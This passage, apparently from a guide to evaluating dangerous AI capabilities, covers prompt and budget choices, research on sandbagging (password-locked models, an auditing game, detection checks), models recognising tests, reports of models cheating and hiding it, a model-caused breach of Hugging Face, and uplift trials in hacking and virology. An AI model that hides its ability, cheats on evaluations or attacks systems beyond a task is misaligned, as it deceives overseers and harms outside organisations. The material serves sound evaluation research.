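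Selecting tasks at random avoids a systematic error in the score but leaves more to chance. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on it in *Evaluating More with Less* by choosing tasks from their descriptions alone. One method groups tasks by features such as type and length and draws from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, this method cut the cost from $225 to $47 with an error of 0.8 percentage points, but it had the lowest typical error on only five of ten benchmarks. Another method, asking a language model to pick hard tasks, found nearly twice as many failures as random selection. This helps with debugging, but a score from those tasks would understate the model's ability.

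### Cheaper runs

Caching is the safest way to save money because the model still reads the same text. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced the cost of long research sessions by 41 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from a fixed system prompt of 10,000 tokens, so a scaffold with short instructions may save less. The cache works only if a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. A changing timestamp at the top of the prompt therefore prevents reuse, and compaction replaces cached conversation with new text. Cached text also expires, after as little as five minutes with some providers, so it may expire while a slow command is running. If the evaluator's $10 already includes the discount, she can't count it again.

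Searching with a cheaper model saves more but may miss what the expensive model could do. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions optimised for a smaller model raised a larger one from 72.5 to 80 per cent on a reasoning task. The smaller model scored 91 per cent with optimised instructions, which suggests that the larger one could have done better with instructions of its own. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts usually helped most on the model used to find them, and that a few did worse than the starting prompt on another model. But in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro did better with a prompt found using another model than with the best prompt optimised on DeepSeek itself. An evaluator who searches with a cheaper model should therefore include the starting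 prompt among the final prompts she tests on the expensive one.

### When to buy longer runs instead

Raising the token limit can improve performance more than a better prompt does. On two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent when it raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which took no technical skill. An evaluator simulating a novice with money should therefore spend on longer runs before searching for better prompts. Because she changes only one setting, she also avoids choosing a prompt that scored best by luck.

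A higher spending limit doesn't always help much. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on investigating past attacks, where doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

Doubling the limit would less than double the cost, because only the runs that reach the old limit continue. In the evaluator's last 100 development runs, 18 reached it. At AISI's price of about $0.85 per million tokens, extending each one by 50 million tokens would cost about $42. If the same share of test runs continued, the test would cost about $10,600 instead of $6,000. The whole plan would cost $12,600 with the development passes and no search, or about $20,500 with the halved search, so she would have to choose between the higher limit and the search.

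The failed runs can guide that choice. If most of them reached the limit while still making progress, she should skip the search and pay for longer runs. But 26 of her 44 failures ended before the limit. More tokens alone would not have made those runs succeed, so she was right to spend some of her money on a better prompt.

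## Testing whether the model is holding back

The model scored 39 per cent on the test, and the evaluator has $6,710 left. So far she has assumed that the model was trying. If it was holding back, it could be capable of scoring well above 39 per cent, and a better prompt or a larger token budget might not have revealed that.

### Why a low score may hide ability

Some models underperform when a high score would count against them. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, gave school mathematics problems to Mistral Large, a model with public weights, and encouraged it to do its best. Before answering, the model read a developer's note warning that it would not be deployed if it scored too well. It then underperformed, although nobody had told it to. An earlier version of this test had the same effect on three closed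 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1.

Models can also lower their scores on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers asked models to reach particular scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Several closed models scored well below their ability.

Training can suppress a skill without any strategy on the model's part. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse may remove open refusals but leave hidden underperformance. The second possibility matters to the evaluator because her helpful-only version may come from such training. A developer could also hide a skill on purpose, which Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing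 Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from inspectors. They also cite an unintended case, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

How much holding back matters for the evaluator's claim depends on when the model does it. If the model hides a skill from everyone who can only send queries, the criminal group can't use that skill either. But if it holds back only when it recognises a test, the group will have the full skill from the first day, and the evaluator's score will understate what the group can do with the model.

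### Building models with a known hidden skill

When an evaluator looks for a hidden skill and finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or her method failed. Researchers therefore test their methods on models whose hidden skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the password-locked model, the usual kind. They fine-tune a model to answer well if the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Someone who doesn't know the password then tries to recover the skill.

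Suppose the model scores *L* without the password, *U* with it, and *E* after the attempt at elicitation. The share of the hidden skill that the attempt recovered is

(*E* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*).

A result of 0 means the method recovered nothing, and 1 means it recovered everything. The result can exceed 1 because a method may also teach the model something new.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked open models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU questions, then fine-tuned them on correct demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others too.

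The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for anyone testing skills that exceed those of the available experts. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. It often worked, but not when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer, because there was nothing to reward. Hacking exercises have reliable checkers, so they suit this method, except for those the model always fails.

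### Comparing ways to unlock them

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden skills from password-locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that the earlier study found prompting and fine-tuning could both recover these skills, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning. It also introduced a harder kind of test model, called circuit-broken, which is trained further so that its internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing.

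Two of the prompting methods need only queries. Few-shot prompting puts correctly solved examples before the question. In prefilling, the evaluator writes the opening words of the model's reply, phrased to commit the model to giving the right answer, and the model continues from there.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) retested these methods on four of the locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, all built from Mistral models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Base" means a model before it was trained to follow instructions, and "instruct" means one after.

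| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning, few added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

On the password-locked models, the query-only methods did much better than fine-tuning, which reverses the earlier ranking. This may be partly because Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while the locks came from training on questions about hazardous knowledge, and their main experiments used only four demonstrations. In the tests by Le and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent of the hidden skill in eleven password-locked models, but less than 20 per cent in a circuit-broken one. Fine-tuning is probably still the strongest of these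 methods when good demonstrations of the right task are available, but the retest is a good reason to try prompting as well.

### A blind test of the testers

In all these studies, the researchers knew the model was locked. An outside evaluator doesn't know whether a model is locked, and may wrongly suspect one that isn't holding back. In December 2025, researchers from UK AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic published a test of this harder task. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which held back unless given a password. A second team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model that it knew wasn't sandbagging.

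In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and study activations, though they relied mainly on the transcripts and prompts. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations. The table shows how confident they were after each phase that a model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
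|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training access, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. With training access, they got two right.

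Transcripts misled the testers because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, while some honest models had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. An automated reader flagged Baobab as sandbagging partly because its score was close to 50 per cent. Yew was the honest Llama that the testers were using for comparison, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The testers expected more from a model that seemed that large, so they were suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

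The prompts were no more reliable. The testers tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. They expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one, but Cedar improved less than two of the honest models did, and irrelevant prompts sometimes helped honest models. The testers also couldn't repeat the runs enough times for so many combinations of prompt, model and task. They correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging after a prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points, but they had also suspected the honest models.

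Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration sharply raised Cedar's scores on one task after another, which revealed that it had been holding back. The testers ran out of time to try this with hacking exercises. Training on other tasks had no effect on Oak's hacking score, so they wrongly became less suspicious of it. The researchers later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from the demonstration was ordinary improvement rather than recovered skill. Honest models also improved with fine-tuning. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a set of science questions.

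Taylor and colleagues caution that these results may not generalise. They used one team of testers, both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and the tasks all had clear right answers. To win, the testers had to rate a sandbagging model at least 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging and an honest one no more than 50 per cent, which probably raised their stated confidence. They also faced people who were trying to fool them. In an easier trial game, where the first team made only a token effort, the testers caught one of two sandbagging models from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model.

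### What queries alone can catch

Worked examples and prefilled answers are most effective on a model that is following something like an instruction to do badly. Niyigaba and colleagues told several open models to underperform on MMLU and then tried to restore their scores. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27 to 73 per cent but lowered a Mistral model's from 24 to 16. A large gain raises the lower bound on what a model can do but doesn't prove that it was sandbagging. Nor does the lack of a gain prove that a model wasn't sandbagging, since the Mistral model had been told to underperform and its score still fell. Some services also don't allow prefilled answers.

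An evaluator can compare a model's results on related tasks to find a skill that is unexpectedly missing. If a model explains a flaw in a program correctly but can't exploit it in an easy exercise, she has reason to look closer. She can also run the developer's previous model on the same exercises and see whether the new model does worse only on the dangerous exercises. This kind of check could catch a model like Oak, but a model like Cedar, which held back on many tasks at once, would seem weaker overall. A gap between tasks can also have an innocent cause, and Yew shows how easily a wrong expectation of what a model can do leads to an accusation.

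Multiple-choice tests allow a further check, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from neuropsychologists who test whether patients are faking. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer. A score far below 25 therefore suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. When Niyigaba and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on school science questions, it scored 6.5 per cent, where guessing would give about 25.

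However, a model can hold back without scoring below chance. When told to hold back, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) therefore shuffles the options and checks whether the model's choices follow the letter or the content. If they follow the letter, the model is not really answering the questions. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answers as well as a normal score. Neither this check nor looking for below-chance scores helps with hacking exercises, where a model that guesses flags would score zero anyway.

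Visible reasoning can provide the most direct evidence that a model is holding back, since the model may write that it should fail on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that this intention may appear in the reasoning even when the model fails to carry it out. Reasoning that shows no such intention is weaker evidence that the model is trying its best. Cedar underperformed without any sign of it in its reasoning or its answers, because its training had already determined when it should do badly, so it had nothing to work out.

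### Whether the model recognises the test

According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers had found by 2025 that leading models could recognise evaluations and behaved differently in them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Their benchmark mixes transcripts from tests with transcripts from real use, and measures both how well a model tells them apart and how easy each test is to recognise. It works with any evaluation that runs in Inspect, a common program for testing language models, so evaluators could use it to check how recognisable their own tests are.

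A model that recognises a test will score too low only if it also tends to do worse in tests. Almost any capable model will recognise an exercise that asks for a hidden flag as a test, and most will try to find the flag anyway. But *In-Context Environments* reports that models underperformed more when researchers made them more aware of being evaluated. It also suggests that tasks with structured, checkable output, such as code, may be more reliable than multiple-choice or free-form questions, which is mildly reassuring about hacking exercises.

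An evaluator can test whether a model is holding back by changing how a task is described while keeping the task the same. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model harmless questions with or without a note that they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation. In both cases, a system prompt gives the model a reason to do badly on such evaluations. If the model scores lower with the note, the difference can't come from the questions, since they are identical.

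*Propensities Please* counts only questions that the model answered correctly in the plain version. Some of those answers may have been lucky, so the score could fall on a second attempt even if the note had no effect. To avoid this, an evaluator who copies the design can keep all the questions and run them several times under both descriptions. The comparison can still miss a model that treats both versions as tests, because it may hold back equally in each.

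### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

If the developer allows grey-box access, the evaluator can run a stronger check by fine-tuning. She trains a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and tests it on other exercises of the same kind. The similarity matters, as Oak showed. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which earlier studies had found useful, but this recovered nothing.

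They conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. To show that a model was sandbagging, the evaluator has to tell whether fine-tuning recovered a hidden skill or taught a new one. A higher score isn't enough, because honest models also improve, as Wei and colleagues' hacking agent did in self-training. If she only wants to measure ability, she can use the higher score without knowing which happened. For her claim about the criminal group, though, she should report that score separately, because the group can't fine-tune the model.

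Some models could defeat the check by performing well whenever they seem to be in training and holding back again afterwards. In reinforcement learning, they might fail so consistently that there is no success to reward.

Researchers have recovered hidden skills in some open models by changing their internals, for example by adding noise to the weights, resetting some activations or switching off parts of the network. But these methods need white-box access.

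### Whether real cases would be harder to unlock

The obvious objection to all this research is that the researchers made the locks themselves. A password lock follows one simple rule, and the researchers had often just trained the model to be good at the hidden task, so the skill was easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also trained some very small models with a lock from the start instead of adding it later, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock. This result and the failure of fine-tuning on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model both suggest that hidden skills can be harder to recover than they are in most password-locked models.

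But a model that underperforms for its own reasons may be easier to catch. It has no built-in rule, so it has to work out in each case whether to hold back, by how much, and how to make its failures believable. As long as models write out their difficult reasoning, some of this should be visible. Cedar and Oak never had to reason this way, which Taylor and colleagues count among the limits of their study.

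Le and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers whenever the prompt described an evaluation, without using a password. In one model, accuracy fell from 85 to 4 per cent when the description was present. Changing its activations restored almost all the lost accuracy, and the same method worked in two other model families. The method failed in three of four trials on a version that wrote its answers freely instead of choosing an option. They say it is untested whether these results carry over to models that begin sandbagging without such training.

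The objection therefore mainly weakens the good results for fine-tuning, which come from favourable conditions. The poor results for queries are biased in the other direction, because one team designed Cedar to escape detection, and a developer is unlikely to produce a model like that by accident. If an evaluator has no reason to distrust the developer, she can give query-only checks that find no sign of holding back more weight than the auditing game suggests. She should give them almost no weight if the developer might want to deceive her.

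### The running example

The evaluator chooses 40 development exercises and runs each one three times under each of two descriptions. One describes the exercise as practice for a course on defending networks, and the other describes it as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation whose results will determine whether the model is released. The 240 runs cost $2,400, which leaves her $4,310.

The model succeeds in 65 of the 120 runs described as practice and 61 of the 120 described as an evaluation. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −4 to 11 if run noise is the same as she measured earlier. She sees no sign that describing a run as an evaluation lowers the score, but she can't rule out a drop of 10 points.

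She also reads the visible reasoning in 40 failed runs, chosen at random from the 183 that her final set-up produced on the test set. She finds no mention of failing on purpose. By the formula for zero successes, such remarks could still occur in up to 7 per cent of the failures.

Finally, she asks the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model on ten of her successful development transcripts and let her test it. The developer refuses, so she can't tell whether training on a few demonstrations would have brought out more capability.

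## When the elicited score overstates practical use

The evaluator found no sign that the model was holding back, so she has no particular reason to think that 39 per cent is too low. But the score may overstate what the criminal group could do to a real company. For instance, she gave the model help that the group may lack, and nobody was guarding the practice systems.

### Help that the user would lack

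An evaluator runs the model in a scaffold built by experts, confirms correct answers and restarts failed attempts. Real users often lack some of this help. An attacker can retry only against a target they can reset, and McFadyen and colleagues found that scores fell on most benchmarks when only the first answer in each run counted.

Two RAND studies show how much depends on the tools around the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attack chains, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The effects were generally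 not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. The researchers think AI helped novices more by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going than by assisting with the attack itself.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

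For these challenges, an agent's score would have badly overstated what most people could do with a chatbot in 2025. By April 2026, the score was a much better guide to what people could do, because a good scaffold was available as a product they could install. RAND changed the models and the scaffold together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also operated the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices again. In at least one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which would have made that challenge easier.

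### Recalled solutions

A model that met an exercise and its solution during training may reproduce the solution without being able to solve a new exercise of the same kind. METR tries to prevent this by writing tasks whose solutions are not on the public web. It also tells evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task on which the model did well. The evidence can include:

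- long verbatim passages from an existing solution
- a working solution written straight out, on a task that normally takes testing and debugging
- proof that the developer fine-tuned the model on the solution, or that the solution appears many times in the training data
- a high score despite poor understanding, strategy or reasoning

A high score on one task compared with others is not sufficient evidence of memorisation. If memorisation has significantly raised a task's score, METR drops the task and recalculates the weights of the rest. If memorisation affects several tasks, the evaluator may have to write new ones.

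An outside evaluator usually can't search the training data, but she can alter an exercise she suspects was in it. She changes the file names, keys and layout so that the old solution no longer works but the exercise still requires the same skill. She should rerun the original alongside the altered version, because if she picked the exercise for its high score, the score will tend to drop a little the second time anyway.

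Memorised knowledge can still help an attacker, because many real systems run old software with published flaws. Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. A remembered exploit works as well on an unpatched system as an original one. The evaluator should therefore discount a memorised flag completely, since it is useless outside its own challenge. She should discount a memorised technique only if her claim is about finding new vulnerabilities.

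### Cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating runs.

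| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Like refusals, these runs do not show whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly. After discarding them, METR had no data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

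METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Better access would not have solved the problem, since METR already had the model's raw reasoning and a version without guardrails. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

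*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AISI, reports the same behaviour in hacking exercises, where every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the evaluation software for answers. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

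Asking the model is a poor way to detect cheating. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, they didn't reliably admit their attempts to cheat, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their visible reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI therefore searches the transcripts with another language model and has staff review them by hand. It says that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. No evaluator can rule out such cheating entirely, since successful concealment would leave the same record.

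A forbidden shortcut may still be evidence of a dangerous skill, because a criminal doesn't have to follow the rules of an exercise. AISI once misconfigured an exercise, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. An evaluator should leave such a run out of the score and describe it separately. If the model only looked up a published solution, the evaluator has learned nothing about how the model would do against a new target.

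### A network that nobody defends

Most hacking exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many in sequence. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk, but failures of this kind would make single-task scores overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack.

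AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whole attacks. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally extract data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI has published these results:

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
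| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Not given | Not given | 6 of 10 |

The figures at 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and those at 100 million from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes the result for the later version. The early Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

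The number of steps completed can overstate a model's progress through an attack. Before Mythos Preview, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. But the researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent, because the remaining ten steps were much longer on average. AISI later estimated that the whole attack would take 20 hours.

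The network also lacks active defenders and much of the defensive software that companies use. A model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Suppose that defenders notice each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, and end the attack as soon as they do. A model that could otherwise complete all 32 steps would then succeed with probability

(1 − *q*)³².

The model succeeds 52 per cent of the time if *q* is 2 per cent, but only 19 per cent of the time if *q* is 5 per cent. This is a simplification, because real defenders miss some noisy attacks entirely and often respond hours later, and a model might work more quietly if it knew someone was watching. Still, the calculation shows that even fairly unreliable detection could stop most long attacks.

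AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once someone has given it network access. AISI does not claim that the model could break into a well-defended system. The narrower conclusion is still worrying because criminal groups can choose weakly defended victims.

### Work done by hand

The gap between a test score and practical use is probably wider in biology, where someone has to carry out the model's advice in a laboratory. According to a post by one of the researchers, published by METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial to find out whether models that scored this well would help beginners with laboratory work.

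*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no instructions for the tasks. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

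The main measure was success in all three core tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people succeeded in all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The first rate is 0.79 times the second, but the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

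The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The less strict measures were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. Participants with models also had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

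CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Together, the studies suggest that a written test would have poorly predicted what novices could do in a laboratory in 2025. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a complete project would have been even harder.

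Poor advice from the models, and not only a lack of practical skill, may explain much of the novices' failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In one cloning task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a way of joining them, which are problems a model can solve without lab work. The original study recorded 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Many had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original figures. However, those 29 may have been more capable than the other participants, who might have done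 worse even with correct advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find a larger effect. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about novices doing laboratory work concerns models more than a year old.

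Newer computer-based tests examine laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory decided. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work. Trained scientists seem to notice a similar gap. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

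### Safeguards in the released product

Evaluators often switch off protections that ordinary customers face. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. A user of the normal service may get much less help.

How far the elicited score overstates practical use depends on the user. In RAND's trial, the model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI access. Of those participants, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-up messages, which made them less efficient. But a determined person could keep asking, and a competent criminal group would also look for a phrasing that gets past the safeguards, as AISI's red team did with GPT-5.5.

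Safeguards can't explain the low success rates in the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. In cyber, the evaluator needs to discount the score for safeguards only if her claim is about the released product. In that case, she should run the same exercises through the public service and have someone try to get around the refusals.

### Why tests may still understate

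These reasons all concern a particular user in a particular setting, and a different user may get more out of a model than the test did. CSIS compares each actor's resources to a partly built ladder. A novice needs a model to supply almost every rung, while a state laboratory may need only one or two. The results of the biology trial with novices therefore do not establish an upper bound on what experts could do with the same models.

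LabBench suggests why experts might gain more than novices. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist might supply such hints without noticing, whereas a novice wouldn't know which ones to give.

Later tools can also make a test result out of date. RAND's harder challenges were almost impossible for people with 2025 chatbots, but agents solved them all a few months after the trial ended, so by spring a low score from the trial would have been falsely reassuring.

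The most striking evidence is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the incident is possibly the first of its kind in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

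The models breached Hugging Face's network, which nobody had simplified for them, and this weakens the argument that they succeed only against practice systems. The breach also shows how misleading a score can be. The models were trying to cheat on their test, so an evaluator who counted such runs as failures would record no success, even though the runs contained better evidence of hacking skill than any captured flag.

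However, one breach shows only that these models could compromise one real company under those conditions, not how often they would succeed elsewhere. The models also had reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't necessarily stop it.

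Defenders can use AI too. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used it after the breach to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders, so even an accurate measure of a model's hacking ability won't show how many more attacks will succeed.

### Measuring the gap

An evaluator can measure some of the gap between the elicited score and practical use. The easiest way is to rescore the saved runs using only the first answer in each, which shows how well a user would do if nobody told him that an answer was wrong.

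She can also give the model to people who didn't build her scaffold. They should resemble the actor in her claim, use tools the actor could obtain and work on the same exercises with the same token budget. She can then compare their results with hers to estimate how much her skill contributed. Their preparation also matters. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40 per cent of the participants given models never uploaded an image, despite four hours of training. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more practice with prompts might not have helped much.

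Sperisen and colleagues want hacking tests to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledge that such tests are complex and expensive and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The Decoder reports that AISI is already building tests with active defences. An evaluator with little money can at least install ordinary monitoring software, count the alerts and end a run after a serious one. She also has to isolate a realistic environment carefully. During a routine AISI cyber test in July 2026, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

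The most direct way to measure what a model adds is an uplift trial, which tests how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If the criminal group could solve 30 per cent of the exercises without the model and 39 per cent with it, the uplift would be only 9 percentage points. A model's own score can't show this because testing the model alone doesn't measure how well people do without it.

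Such trials need many participants when success is rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

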